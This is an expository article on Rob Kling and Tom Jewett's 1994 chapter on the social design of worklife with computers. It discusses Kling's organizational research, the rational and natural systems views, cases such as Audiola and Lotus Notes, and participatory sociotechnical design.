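# Rob Kling and Tom Jewett on the Social Design of Worklife with Computers

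## Kling's research on computing in organizations before 1994

*The Social Design of Worklife with Computers and Networks* is a chapter by Rob Kling and Tom Jewett on how to design work that people do with computers. It appeared in September 1994, on pages 239 to 293 of volume 39 of the book series *Advances in Computers*, with the subtitle "A Natural Systems Perspective". "Worklife" here means the conditions of a person's job: tasks and skills, pace, control over the work, relations with others, and prospects. Kling and Jewett argue that designers should see an organization as an "open natural system", whose members have their own interests, habits and histories, rather than as an instrument built for agreed goals. The argument grew out of two decades of research on computerization, meaning how organizations adopt computer systems and how work changes when they do.

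Much of that research came from the University of California, Irvine, where Kling held posts in computer science, management and the Public Policy Research Organization, according to the note on the editors in Kling, Olin and Poster's *Postsuburban California*. Jewett and Kling published a study in 1991 of how a social science research team adopted computing. In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling (1993) counted almost 20 years of empirical studies, which puts the start of the research in the early 1970s.

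In 1976, in one of the larger Irvine projects, Kling and several colleagues studied how 42 American local governments supplied computing to departments such as finance, police and urban planning. Kling looked at the planners in eight cities, and *The Web of Computing* (Kling and Scacchi, 1982) reports his findings. Planners in two of the cities never asked the municipal data processing center for help with analysis. Those in St. Louis got adequate service. Those in the other five got poor service and took their work outside the city government, some of them to universities. Kling and Scacchi trace such problems to the way a data processing staff organizes itself. A center that produces payrolls and scheduled reports hires people for that work and tunes its computer to it. Its staff find it a nuisance when a planner wants to run an analysis thirty times without knowing in advance what the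 result should look like, even if the computer could do the job well.

Many computer scientists did not expect this sort of result. In a second 1993 paper, *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, Kling complains that they commonly portrayed organizations as cooperative, with simple, clear goals and obedient members. To explain what was wrong with this view, Kling and his coauthors turned to sociology for a different account of organizations.

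### Three views of an organization

W. Richard Scott, a sociologist at Stanford, gave the standard account in *Organizations: Rational, Natural, and Open Systems* (1981). In *Reflections on a Half-Century of Organizational Sociology* (2004), he credits Alvin Gouldner with comparing rational and natural systems in 1959, after a generation of social scientists had talked to people in their workplaces and found much that the engineers' charts left out.

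In the rational systems view, an organization is an instrument designed to reach specific goals. Its most important features are how clear those goals are and how far formal rules and roles govern the work. A town library, for example, has the goal of lending books, job descriptions that divide the labor, and rules that set the loan period and the fines. On this view, if books come back late, the library needs a better rule or stricter enforcement.

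The natural systems view treats a library as a social group like any other. Its members pursue several interests, some shared and some not, often through informal ties. One librarian cares about the children's reading hour and another about the local history collection, and the desk staff quietly waive fines for regulars. A later textbook by Scott and Gerald Davis, which Understanding Society's *Organizations as open systems* (2019) quotes at length, adds that the goals an organization announces often differ from those that govern what people do, and that even when the two agree, part of everyone's effort goes into keeping the organization alive. Librarians might, for example, spend the spring lobbying against closure instead of lending books.

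The open systems view, which reached the field in the 1960s, also considers an organization's surroundings. The council sets the library's budget, publishers set the terms for electronic books, and students fill the reading room when school lets out at half past three. Librarians also bring professional standards that the town did not write. For some purposes, these outside ties matter more than anything that happens inside the library.

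The rational, natural and open systems views of organizations answer two separate questions, which Scott and Davis (2015) treat as two axes in *Organization*. The first is whether an organization is a disposable means to an end, as in the rational view, or something its members value for itself, as in the natural view. The second is whether it is self-contained or shaped throughout by its environment. An analyst can therefore hold an open and rational view, as many management theorists did when they asked which formal structure suits which market. Kling and Jewett's "open natural system" combines the open view with the natural one. Kling had already classified his earlier work this way in *Behind the Terminal*, where he calls the models that he and Scacchi had built "a form of naturalistic, open systems models" and cites Scott.

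### Two ways to analyze a computer system

Those models come from *The Web of Computing*, which Kling wrote with Walt Scacchi, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. *The Web of Computing* was written for an earlier volume of the series that included the 1994 chapter. Kling and Scacchi read a large body of writing about computers in organizations and found in it two contrasting sets of assumptions, which few of the writers had stated openly.

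They call the first set the discrete-entity model. An analyst who uses it treats a computer system as a self-contained tool whose benefits, costs and skill requirements can largely be identified in advance. Trained staff, good documentation and reliable electricity matter too, but the analyst assumes that the organization can supply them as needed, and plans for them separately. The analyst also treats formal goals, formal procedures and the system's formal features as good guides to what people will do. In this model, progress happens when a better device replaces a worse one (direct substitution) or when a new device adds its capabilities to those of the old (incremental aggregation).

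An analyst who uses the web model examines the system together with the people, resources and past commitments on which it depends. In a new organization, this analyst asks what people do there rather than what equipment it has. The analyst can identify only some of the benefits and costs in advance, because they vary with the setting. Supporting resources are scarce, and some of them belong to other departments or other firms. Kling and Scacchi call formal goals and procedures a "fair-to-poor guide" to what goes on.

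Kling and Scacchi use a freeway to illustrate the difference between the discrete-entity model and the web model. A planner must predict the effect of a new road from a city, through its suburbs, to a rural resort. If the planner assumes that the demand for trips is fixed, the new lanes should relieve the old ones. But earlier highway projects show that people make more trips when trips are quick, so a planner who studies them will see that total travel may rise and the rush hour may be about as slow as before. This second approach, the web model, requires the planner to know much more. Kling and Scacchi concede that it is cumbersome, and that the discrete-entity model is sometimes useful because it is simple. They recommend the web model where several groups, such as three departments of one firm, must cooperate to build or run a system.

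Kling and Scacchi show how quickly the number of groups involved in a computer system grows by asking who would have to meet to fix a problem. If a factory's list of missing parts arrives three days late and full of errors, the meeting would need purchasing, receiving and the stockroom, which supply the data, as well as the clerks who type it in, the programmer who maintains the program and the operator who runs it. Kling and Scacchi call this chain of dependence a "production lattice" and count it as part of the computer system.

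### Inventory control at Audiola

The parts list comes from Kling and Scacchi's teaching case about Audiola, a fictional Los Angeles audio equipment maker with 500 employees and $60 million in annual sales. They combined several organizations they had studied and added constraints they had encountered elsewhere, so that one case could illustrate all their themes.

In 1974 Audiola was under pressure from Japanese competitors, and its senior industrial engineer wanted tighter control over a stock of 12,000 parts. The firm already kept its accounts on a minicomputer from a minor vendor, Datacrunch, which also offered an inventory program called TRACKER. Audiola installed TRACKER in 1975. Within a year, inventory accuracy had risen from 80 to 94 percent, the value of parts on hand had fallen by 20 percent, five clerical jobs had been eliminated, and the program had paid for itself. The firm added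 terminals and a bigger computer in 1976. In 1977 its programmers rewrote TRACKER in DATAMAZE, Datacrunch's database language, to make new reports easier to produce. The engineer who had wanted tighter control of the inventory later became a vice president.

The discrete-entity model describes events well up to this point. Because every step had either replaced something weaker or added something new, the model predicts that by 1979 Audiola's production managers should have had better control over parts and schedules than they ever had with paper records. A further module to track shop-floor jobs and their labor costs should have improved that control again.

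In the story, people who understood TRACKER left, and the quality of its data declined. Overworked purchasing agents put off updating the delivery times of parts, so orders went out too early or too late. Supervisors resented the new shop-floor module, and its reports were often wrong because jobs had moved on before anyone processed their tickets, or had gone back for repairs. The production controllers returned to scheduling by hand, which gave everybody less reason to enter accurate data. Managers still used TRACKER to watch inventory levels. They used some of its reports as they came, corrected others in pen and ignored the rest. Kling and Scacchi think that neither "success" nor "failure" describes this well, and that typical systems are much the same.

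An analyst using the web model could have foreseen Audiola's troubles only in part. In 1977 such an analyst would have asked who was going to maintain a program in a language peculiar to one small vendor, at a firm that paid programmers badly. But Kling and Scacchi admit that optimism about staff and machines seemed warranted that year, and that many of Audiola's later troubles began in the stereo market. The analyst could have identified where the firm was exposed, but not when trouble would come. Audiola is also not evidence for either model, because Kling and Scacchi wrote the story themselves. They say that a composite with so many constraints "cannot be used to test" the models.

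### What the field studies found

Kling and Scacchi state five propositions. Two concern the setting: computing staffs specialize, as the city planners discovered, and conditions outside a department, such as pay scales and labor markets, limit what it can do with computers. The other three explain how an organization moves from one system to the next.

An organization's past commitments limit its present choices. By 1979 Audiola had outgrown its computer, and the vendor's next model would have cost $300,000, plus about $400,000 to convert the programs. The old machine would have sold for $35,000. An analyst who asks only which product is best will miss the difficulty of leaving the present one. Much of that difficulty has nothing to do with equipment, because staff have learned the old system and departments have come to rely on its reports.

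Narrow incentives drive decisions. The staff who learned DATAMAZE at Audiola used the experience to get better jobs elsewhere, and the firm gave computer time to engineering analyses it could sell before it gave any to TRACKER. Real organizations act on similar incentives. Kling had studied a welfare information system in a southern city, whose developers and users praised its efficiency, but he found few efficiency gains. The system helped the city bargain with federal auditors and seek more federal money, and for that purpose having the system mattered more than using it. The city was hardly irrational, since it got something it wanted, but a designer working from the official purpose would have misunderstood what the system was for.

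People also adapt systems piece by piece, a process Kling and Scacchi call "fitting and packaging". TRACKER grew from a coherent program with three main files into a loose collection with six, and nobody had documented it. The best evidence of this process comes from CSRO, their pseudonym for a computer science research center with about 60 researchers. Scacchi observed CSRO and an insurance company between 1977 and 1979 and interviewed more than 30 people in each. CSRO had electronic mail, a bulletin board, text editors and an archive for old files, which was advanced for the time. Nobody had planned the collection. Users had written one part and staff specialists another, and other organizations had supplied the mail programs. Newcomers learned the system by using it or by asking a colleague.

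CSRO is a real counterpart to the imaginary freeway. A forecast based on capacity alone would have been wrong each time the center expanded. Users avoided the crowded computer by working at night. Whenever the center added processing power or memory, they moved their large programs back into the daytime, and within a few months congestion drove them out again. The center also doubled its disk storage, and users filled it so fast that managers took away some of the new disks to keep a reserve.

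These are good observations, but they are not a test. Both organizations were rich showcases of computing, and Scacchi found few open fights over resources in either, so the cases provide little evidence about the conflicts of interest central to the natural systems view. More generally, an analyst who may bring in history, careers and labor markets can nearly always explain trouble after it occurs. Forecasting is harder, and *The Web of Computing* reports few forecasts. The boldest is by Seymour Goodman, who studied Soviet computing and concluded that better disks or other components would not fix the country's weakness in software, because its planned economy kept programmers too far from the people who used their programs. Kling and Scacchi themselves list careful tests against rival models as work still to do.

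They put practical guidelines on the same list. Their only advice is in a footnote, which suggests that designers build up the supporting resources early and look for ways around outside constraints. This left systems designers in an awkward position. Audiola's inventory program seemed sound as a piece of information processing. It ran into trouble because purchasing agents had no time to enter data, the salary scale drove programmers away, and other jobs came ahead of it in the queue for the computer. Designers did not usually see any of these as theirs to design, so it was unclear what they should design if a computer system depended this much on its setting.

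## The 1994 chapter: rational and open natural views of an organization

To decide how much of a system's setting to design, designers need some idea of how the people in it will behave. Kling and Jewett's 1994 chapter contrasts two such ideas, the rational systems view and the open natural systems view. No open copy of the chapter seems to exist online, but Kling drew the same contrast in three papers he wrote alone at about that time: *Behind the Terminal* (1993), *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science* (1993), and *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (1996). The last, an essay in a collection on computerization, cites the chapter for both views.

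### What a designer would wrongly expect

On the rational view, an organization should dissolve once it has met its goals. On the natural view, its members will try to keep it going, and in *Behind the Terminal* Kling expected American military officers to defend the size and influence of the armed forces after the Soviet bloc collapsed. He saw the same behavior in central data processing departments, which lost their near monopoly on computing as cheaper machines let other departments run their own. Such a department may insist on building a new system even when its colleagues could quickly buy a better one. A designer with the rational view would take the central staff's recommendation as technical advice and miss that the staff are also trying to secure work for themselves.

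The same designer would expect two divisions of one firm to want compatible computers. But Kling and his colleagues studied an engineering firm where one division chose a different vendor from the main division's so that it would have a plausible reason to acquire or write its own software. Otherwise, its engineers might have had to accept whatever the main division picked. In *The Centrality of Organizations*, Kling cites two decades of studies that found large organizations often split into coalitions with conflicting ideas about goals. The computer projects a coalition favored often made some economic sense but also strengthened its leaders, who often exaggerated how much was known about the projects' economic value.

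Even without a quarrel, one person may do the work that a system requires while another gets the benefit. Group calendars, a feature of several office systems in the 1980s, let people schedule a meeting by checking everybody's appointments. Christine Bullen and John Bennett studied 25 organizations with such software and found that people almost everywhere valued the electronic mail but rarely used the calendars to set up meetings. Kling thinks that Jonathan Grudin, a groupware researcher, found a deeper explanation than the usual one, which was clumsy software. Managers are more likely to call meetings, and they have secretaries to keep their calendars current. Professionals rarely have secretaries and must update their own. A designer who assumes that people will readily share their schedules would improve the screens, but people might still leave their calendars empty.

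Formal procedures also mislead designers who take them as a full description of the work and simply program them. In 1990 the state of Massachusetts billed the town of Princeton one cent in interest after the town had paid a ten-cent tax underpayment. Each transaction cost 29 cents in postage and several dollars in staff and computing time. Kling observes that the program was probably working as designed, since it charged interest on every underpayment. A clerk would presumably have let the cent go, but nobody writes such judgment into the rules, so a designer who has only the rules will not expect to lose it. Rules about service can be just as poor a guide, since Kling finds that powerful users often get better treatment where computing staff have some discretion.

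The two views also lead designers to draw the boundary of a system in different places. Kling imagines a university with 50 powerful workstations and 20 minicomputers, all running the Unix operating system. This equipment might serve the computer scientists well, but an economist there may need programs that colleagues at other universities use and that run only on other machines. A designer who looked only at the equipment list would miss this and expect the whole faculty to be well served. The economist's colleagues elsewhere also help to judge the economist's work, so they belong in the analysis although they have never touched the university's computers. Kling's rule is to include whatever the users depend on, take into account or are hindered by, even if they are unaware of it. The rule covers the distant colleagues but, he notes, excludes "advanced industrial societies since 1900".

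A designer with the rational view would also expect people to adopt a better system because it is better. The US Social Security Administration was sending out over 40 million checks a month with a payments system from the 1950s, and many of the old programs survived largely intact into the early 1980s. The agency tried to overhaul the system at least three times in 15 years and failed. Congress changed the eligibility rules in the late 1970s, but the changes were not in the software until at least five years later. Kling calls this "institutional inflexibility", and adds that a stable and useful system is harder to replace than a poor one that few people rely on. He concedes that he had no detailed accounts of the failed overhauls, so the case is stronger evidence that the system was hard to replace than of why it was.

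### Kling's criticism of *Computing the Future*

Kling found the rational view in *Computing the Future*, an influential 1992 report from the US National Research Council, edited by Juris Hartmanis and Herbert Lin. The report urged academic computer scientists to take more interest in applications and argued that the economic and social gains justified close to a billion dollars a year of research funding. In *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, Kling welcomes the advice but objects that the report's many stories of useful computing depend on unexamined assumptions about organizations.

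One set of stories concerns computer models, which scientists and officials supposedly use to make better decisions. Kling asks what follows if officials decide first and then use the model to justify the decision. His colleagues Kenneth Kraemer and John King had studied economic forecasting in Washington, where Congress and the President's budget office each produce forecasts. The American system of checks and balances deliberately sets the two at odds. A designer who assumed that they shared a goal would expect a more accurate model to settle their disputes, but Kling thinks such models sometimes serve as "persuasion support systems". He does not say this of all modeling, and allows that people may use the same model to explore a question at one time and to win an argument at another. He also conjectures, without citing such a study, that the report's global warming models might look less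 scientific if someone studied their use in policymaking.

He makes a similar complaint about encryption. *Computing the Future* explains how two people, Bob and Alice, can exchange messages reliably if each keeps a secret key. In an office, keeping the key secret is hard. A key of 100 digits may have to be stored on a magnetic card, which people lose, and a group whose members come and go may share one key until it is hardly secret.

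The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is his strongest example. Between 1985 and 1987 it was involved in six known accidents that killed several patients and seriously injured others. *Computing the Future* discusses only the parts of reliability that researchers can study under laboratory-like conditions. The machine did have software and hardware flaws that could be studied this way, but its manufacturer treated each repair as the final one, and the accidents continued. Jonathan Jacky, who studied the case, partly blamed pressure for speed and a screen design that did not make important error messages stand out. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner gave less weight to the operators' working conditions and more to the poor channels for warning regulators and other hospitals. On either account, an engineer who looked only at the machine would have missed some of the causes of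 the accidents.

Kling grants that computer science departments could refuse to study organizations without being inconsistent. They would then have to stop making claims about the value of computers in organizations, and warn employers that their graduates might know nothing special about the subject.

### Lotus Notes at a consulting firm

Lotus Notes was a program that let people in different offices share messages, memos and databases of documents. In 1991 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse licensed 10,000 copies, and several newspapers and business magazines published glowing reports. David Kirkpatrick, a *Fortune* journalist, claimed that tools of this kind "virtually compel companies to reengineer themselves". He argued that they spread power more widely, and upset the people used to having it, by giving lower-level workers information that only senior managers had seen before. On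 this account, the enthusiasm should come from lower-level workers. Kling supports the argument by pointing out that junior staff would very much like to read their superiors' memos about bonuses or plans to fire people.

Wanda Orlikowski, a professor of information systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people at a large consulting firm used Notes in the months after its installation began. She published this field study in 1992 as *Learning from Notes*. The firm's chief information officer had acquired the program so that offices around the world could share their expertise quickly, and he believed that its possibilities would "become obvious" to anyone who used it. He overestimated how obvious they would be and how much time busy professionals would spend learning the program.

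The response depended on a person's position in the firm. Kling explains that in such firms the partners own the business and have something close to tenure. Most of their income comes from the profits of the projects they manage, and some from a share of the whole firm's profits. The associates are salaried consultants whom the firm reviews every year and either promotes or asks to leave. After seven to nine years, a few of those who remain become partners, with incomes that could start at over $200,000. A separate salaried staff runs services such as accounting and computing and does not compete for partnerships.

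Associates could not bill clients for the hours they spent learning Notes, and those who did not bill enough hours risked losing their jobs. Sharing knowledge was even worse for them, because they won promotion partly by knowing something special, and putting that knowledge into a common database gave it to rivals for the same few places. Sharing might help the firm, but it would hurt the associate who contributed. Partners had secure jobs, and their share of the firm's profits gave them a reason to want the knowledge spread. The support staff also had secure jobs. Orlikowski found that the partners and the support staff were the most willing to learn Notes and share what they knew, while the associates held back, which is the opposite of what Kirkpatrick's account implies.

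Kling presents the two accounts as the rational and natural views of the same company, which is a little too neat. Orlikowski did not name her firm. Kling says that people widely believed it to be a regional office of Price Waterhouse, then treats this as settled. Kirkpatrick also reasoned from interests, since the senior managers in his account dislike Notes because it reduces their control. He was thinking of information that managers would have to release to their juniors, whereas the associates were guarding their own expertise. The chief information officer is a better example of the rational view, because he assumed that what was good for the firm would appeal to everyone in it. Orlikowski's evidence against that assumption is good, but it comes from one firm in the early months of use, and some of the associates might have changed their minds later.

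### Is the rational view a caricature?

Some of Kling's early readers thought he had misrepresented ordinary systems analysis. He answered them on Usenet, an online discussion network, in *Incorporating Org Behaviour into Systems Analysis* (Kling, 1992). He said he was criticizing a narrow form of analysis, and that his discrete-entity and web models were both "ideal types", meaning deliberately simplified patterns. He agreed that the best practitioners paid close attention to social matters, but thought less sensitive methods were still common. As evidence, he offered a message from a manager whose organization was redesigning its business with a charting method that left out social relationships and physical constraints.

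A single message is weak evidence. Some assumptions in the discrete-entity model are also so strong that few analysts would have accepted them, such as the assumption that organizations have enough resources to support all their computing projects at once. Kling would say that analysts planned as if this were true, whatever they believed, and the history of underfunded training and support makes that plausible. But then he had to infer the rational view from other people's plans and stories. He admits in *The Centrality of Organizations* that supporters of the two views seldom argued with each other.

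The inference sometimes goes wrong. Kling assigns the rational view to Henry Jay Becker, who studied computers in schools. Becker estimated that well-supported computing would cost about $550 per student each year for equipment and $1,400 for staff, and thought schools could manage it if reformers faced up to the full cost. Kling contrasts him with Steven Hodas, who thought teachers resisted computers because the machines threatened their expertise and authority. Yet Becker's insistence on paying for support staff is much the same advice Kling had been giving systems analysts for a decade. Hodas did not dispute the costs, and both men could be right.

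Kling has a better defense than the one he gave on Usenet. According to Robbin and Day, in *On Rob Kling*, he never rejected the rational models outright and used them when they explained the evidence. In his discussion of productivity, for example, he considers a part-time office assistant who earns $6 an hour and prints ten short letters a week. A $2,000 laser printer would save her about ten minutes a week, worth some $50 a year, so she would feel more productive while the organization became less so. The printer could pay off if a dozen better-paid full-time assistants with more letters to print shared it. Kling can work this out without considering coalitions or career ladders, because the goal is clear, the costs are easy to count and nobody loses by the purchase. The calculation would not have helped with Notes, where the people who had to supply the knowledge stood to lose by sharing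 it.

### Explaining and predicting

The natural systems view can produce testable claims. An analyst who knew the firm's promotion rules could have predicted the associates' reluctance before anyone installed Notes. The same reasoning suggests that junior consultants would share more at a firm that did not force them out, or at one that counted contributions toward promotion. Kling cites research finding that people are more likely to share information when they have special incentives or when the system shows them that others value the effort.

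However, nobody seems to have made the prediction about Notes in advance. If the associates had shared eagerly, an analyst could have said that they wanted the partners to notice how much they knew. An analyst who takes the natural systems view looks at careers and rewards, but still has to judge which interest will prevail. The associates did behave rationally, as an economist might point out, but this doesn't support the rational systems view, which is about whether the organization acts as an instrument for shared goals. It does mean that much of the explanation comes from ordinary reasoning about incentives, which people could do without having read any sociology.

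Near the end of *Behind the Terminal*, Kling says he would like to offer a neat method for finding the resources a system will need, but does not have one. He also says that an analyst cannot fully fix the boundaries of a situation beforehand, and he doubts that good theories of how computing changes over time will arrive soon, since theories of how organizations change are also weak. He does generally expect new systems to take longer to become useful than their sponsors think. Kling and Scacchi had already cited careful studies in which the direct benefits people expected from automated systems did not come easily. A planner could use this expectation to correct an optimistic schedule, but could not use it to predict which of two projects would fail.

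*Behind the Terminal* contains one forecast with a date. Kling describes how the programming language COBOL and the operating system MS-DOS had become entrenched because so many organizations had already invested in them, but says he would be surprised if they were still as entrenched in 30 years. He was right about MS-DOS, but 30 years later many banks and government agencies still ran COBOL, as his own account of the Social Security Administration might have led him to expect.

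## The 1994 chapter: designing work together with computer systems

Designers who cannot predict which systems will fail can still change the conditions in which people use them. At Audiola, for example, someone could have given the purchasing agents time to enter delivery dates. Kling and Jewett called their subject social design, which means designing a computer system and the working arrangements around it together. Kling gave practical advice on social design in other papers of the period, especially a survey he wrote with Charles Dunlop, a philosopher at the University of Michigan-Flint.

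That survey, Kling and Dunlop's *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (1992), covers a group of researchers who wanted to redesign work and software at the same time. They argued that a new system brings few important economic benefits unless responsibilities, working relationships and rewards change with it. Designers therefore have to learn about people's schedules, habits and shortages, and future users should help specify both the software and the new way of working.

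Organizations often make these choices without noticing. In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling imagines a university department where the faculty use IBM PCs and dot matrix printers, while the secretaries use Macintoshes and share two laser printers. The chair considers replacing two dot matrix printers with laser printers. The inventory would look better, but some professors would lose a printer that worked with their machines, and the secretaries would gain two. In the 1980s, many organizations made a similar choice when they bought stand-alone personal computers. Kling and Dunlop think people liked these machines partly because they no longer had to wait for busy specialists to change a program. They call the result a "tacit social design that gave their workers more autonomy".

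A computer system might cut costs, provide a new service or make the work more interesting, but no system improves everything at once, and the choice depends on whose values prevail. Kling had a National Science Foundation grant to study such values from 1994 to 1996. He planned to compare three organizations, all of which could use the same word processor: one that used computers to narrow jobs and limit workers' discretion, one that used them to encourage initiative and learning, and one that added new services while disturbing working relationships as little as possible.

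Researchers in this group disagreed about which profession designers should imitate. Pelle Ehn, a Scandinavian researcher, proposed architecture. Kling preferred urban planning, because planners deal with many structures at once and with residents who live in different ways. Both thought mathematics was the right tool for judging an algorithm, but not a sound foundation for systems that ordinary people would use. Kling and Dunlop call the mathematical tradition in systems design "intellectually bankrupt", which is too harsh, because a benefits program still has to pay the right amounts, however well its designers have arranged the office around it.

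### Control and coordination

How much a designer can do about control depends on why managers buy computers. Harry Braverman, an influential Marxist writer, argued in 1974 that capitalism drives managers to keep tightening their control over workers to cut labor costs. Abbe Mowshowitz extended the argument to offices, where he expected clerks to face factory discipline and professionals to lose much of their independence. Andrew Clement feared that personal computers would be "Trojan horses" that people would welcome as their own tools and companies would later connect to central machines. If these writers were right, social design would have little chance, because managers would always choose the arrangement that gave them the most control.

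Kling and Dunlop agree that managers and their subordinates often have conflicting interests, but object that these writers treat all organizations as alike. They note that some managers try to raise productivity by giving people more responsibility and better pay, citing Jewett and Kling's research from 1990. Workers also become skilled at getting around incentive schemes and monitoring. A central computer makes tight control easier, but electronic mail needs a shared system too, so having one does not determine how managers will behave. Kling also objected to the opposite view. When Ehn argued that cooperation is the dominant element in group work, Kling replied that "most workplaces are much less coercive than chain gangs" but that most working relationships also include some competition and control.

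Whether managers monitor workers electronically depends on the setting. Paul Attewell, a sociologist, pointed out that managers watch whatever costs them most. The head of a group that invests millions of dollars will worry more about bad decisions than about a few thousand dollars in salaries. Where labor is the main expense and mistakes cost little, a manager has more reason to count keystrokes. Attewell concluded in 1991 that practical conditions discouraged computer surveillance in the vast majority of workplaces. Where managers do adopt it, the designer should consider what the supervisor will stop doing. A supervisor who reads activity counts at a distance has fewer chances to talk with people about their work and their lives than one who walks around the office.

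Control can come from other departments as well as from managers. Kling and Suzanne Iacono studied inventory systems in manufacturing firms in 1984 and found that people in one department used the information to hold people in other departments to the organization's norms. At a firm like Audiola, such a system might show stockroom staff how late the purchasing department had been in meeting its delivery dates. This could cause a quarrel that a designer who thought only about managers and their subordinates would not expect.

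A system that lets everybody talk to everybody doesn't remove the hierarchy either. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied computerized workplaces, described a large drug company whose managers complained that people treated their casual electronic remarks as policy. About 130 professional women there formed a private electronic conference. Male managers felt threatened by it, upper managers discouraged participation, and many of the women soon dropped out. Kling and Dunlop suspect that electronic groups form most easily where upper managers consider them safe, except in places such as universities that have strong norms against censorship. One company is not much evidence for this guess.

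Kling and Jewett also thought that few employees worked from home because managers wanted to watch them, and that better conferencing technology would not change this. Working from home became common after 2020, but by then conferencing had improved greatly and a pandemic had left many managers no choice. It is therefore hard to say whether managers' wish to watch employees or the limits of the technology had been the greater obstacle.

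### Skills gained and lost

Judith Perrolle applied Braverman's argument to professional skills. Programs called application generators let clerks on $20,000 a year write some of the software that had required university-trained programmers on $40,000, and she expected expert systems to do the same to other professions. She argued that as a job came to need less skill, its pay, status and independence would fall too. Kling and Dunlop answered that spreadsheets, a major reason businesses bought personal computers in the mid-1980s, had mostly opened up new work for professionals and sometimes for their assistants.

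It is hard to say whether a job has gained or lost skill without knowing who will do it. Suppose a law firm reorganizes its routine documents so that secretaries can produce them. Producing them full-time would bore a lawyer, but it might fascinate someone who has been typing letters and wants to become a paralegal. A designer would have to find out who will take the job and what they did before.

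Workers may also not notice when software reduces the skill their jobs require. In a field study published in 1991, Orlikowski examined a large computer consulting firm that hired graduates with no significant computing experience and gave them software tools for designing systems. The tools enforced a fixed order of steps. For example, a consultant had to define a data table fully before using it in a program. The firm spent less effort on training these recruits than it had on earlier ones, and its managers reported billing clients for their work at higher multiples. The recruits liked the menus and the easy editing, and did not realize that their jobs had once taken more skill. Some of the more experienced consultants worked around the restrictions when they were short of time, although their managers disapproved.

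This complicates any attempt to protect skills by consulting users. The recruits had no earlier way of working to compare with the tools, so they would probably have said they were satisfied. The designer would also have needed to ask the older consultants and decide whose opinion should count for more.

### Pay and promotion

A designer at the firm that installed Lotus Notes could have proposed new promotion rules along with the program. But rewards include status, and people may defend their status even when a system works.

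At a paper plant that Zuboff studied, a new expense tracking system showed machine operators the cost of each batch of paper while they were making it. They had never had this information in time to use it. Many of them valued it and experimented with their controls, and costs fell significantly. The managers who started the project had bypassed some middle managers and worked directly with the operators, so that the operators would feel the system was theirs. When it succeeded, the middle managers first tried to share the credit and then introduced policies that limited its use. Kling and Dunlop think these managers were protecting their jobs and status. The project's designers had thought carefully about the operators' jobs but apparently too little about the middle managers' jobs.

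Pay also affects how much more productive a worker must become to justify a computer. In *The Centrality of Organizations*, Kling compares a clerk who earns $20,000 a year with an executive who earns $100,000, each given $10,000 of equipment. To pay for it over three years, the clerk must become about 15 percent more productive, the equivalent of six hours a week, while the executive must become only about 3 percent more productive. A manager who judges every purchase this way will press hardest on the worst-paid staff. Kling observes that organizations can also save money by reallocating responsibility, removing layers of management or cutting internal reviews, and that computerization often seems to work best as part of such a reform.

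Bullen and Bennett's study of office groups gives this some support. The best-performing groups were not always the most computerized, and their members and managers had worked hard to set clear goals and reward commitment. But success may make people more committed and surer of their goals, so the study cannot show that the rewards caused the performance.

### Training, repair and advice

Kling calls the resources that make a system usable "computing infrastructure". They include equipment, space and electricity, but also training, advice, people who can use and repair the machines, and rules for sharing resources. He compares this infrastructure to New York's subways and sewers, which the skyscrapers depend on but few people picture when they think of the city's architecture. Kling and Dunlop reject other writers' division of an organization's "technical infrastructure" from its "human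 infrastructure" because each depends on the other. For instance, a laser printer is of little use in an office where nobody can install its software.

Managers underestimate this part of the work because they expect computers to be simple. In a case Clement reported, managers told secretaries that their new systems were "super typewriters" that required no special training, and the managers were very mistaken. Training also looks expensive compared with the software. An organization might spend $500 of a professional's time on learning a $150 package, and a manager who sees only the invoice will budget for less than a quarter of the total.

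Kling and Dunlop think organizations typically left office workers to learn from manuals and from each other. They give the minor example of a research administrator at a large food company, whom one of them had met (they do not say which). He wanted to print the headings of a budget in bigger, bolder type, and he knew his spreadsheet program could do it because he had seen such a report in an advertisement. He would have had to learn the program's macro language, but nothing in the manual indicated this. The company employed computer consultants, but they were too busy installing new machines to answer questions, and the administrator blamed himself for the problem.

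Even a trained user needs help when something breaks. Les Gasser, who studied routine computing work, found that systems often behaved in ways people did not expect, and that better equipment reduced these surprises without eliminating them. People depended on other busy groups for data and repairs, and those groups were not organized to respond to emergencies. A designer can plan for this by choosing a simpler system, paying for advisers, or leaving people enough time to work around the faults.

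Jewett and Kling examined such matters in their 1991 article on a social science research team, a case study of infrastructure, strategies and skills. Kling and Dunlop cite Jewett and Kling's work to argue that imperfect systems force people to develop extra skills and that new technology alone is unlikely to improve work. *Behind the Terminal* also includes a case study of desktop computing in one work group over time, which may concern the same team. Academic researchers have unusual freedom to arrange their own work, so such a case is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does in an insurance office.

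In a broader comparison in 1989, Stephen Lepore, Kling, Iacono and Joey George found that people reported better worklives in the groups with the best-developed training and consulting. This is the most direct evidence in Kling's papers that infrastructure matters to workers as well as to output, but it is only a correlation. A group with money for training may also have higher pay, more staff or a more considerate manager, any of which could improve worklives. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to improve training in only some of the groups and then ask everyone again.

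### Participation and Mumford's sociotechnical design

Kling and Dunlop recommend putting user representatives on design teams, and say that designs that deny users much voice seem "paternalistic at best and oppressive at worst". They acknowledge that users with weak technical skills may have little influence in a team of managers and engineers. They also note that participation works best when a system has few users, perhaps fewer than 50, whereas an airline reservation system has thousands. For systems that large, they consider some participation better than none, but designers must find representatives who are both typical of other users and willing to put in the effort.

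Enid Mumford of Manchester University had been running such projects since the 1960s. She followed an approach called sociotechnical design, developed by the Tavistock Institute, which a group of therapists and researchers had founded in London in 1946. The approach aimed for "joint optimization" of the social and technical systems, so that machines would not determine how people worked. As Mumford recounts in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006), Tavistock analysts first divided the work into sets of related tasks and made a work group responsible for each. They then looked for points where the work tended to go wrong and gave the group control over them. Management continued to coordinate the wider system.

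Mumford brought these ideas to offices. In the 1970s most of her projects helped clerks reorganize their work around new systems for tasks such as invoicing and stock control. Before the organization installed a system, the future users redesigned their own department's jobs, with the systems analysts as their technical advisers. These users had a larger role than Kling and Dunlop's user representatives, because they led the design of the jobs. One of the biggest projects was XSEL, an expert system that helped sales staff at the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computers. Design continued after installation, and Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock, made it a principle that designers must keep rethinking their work as conditions change.

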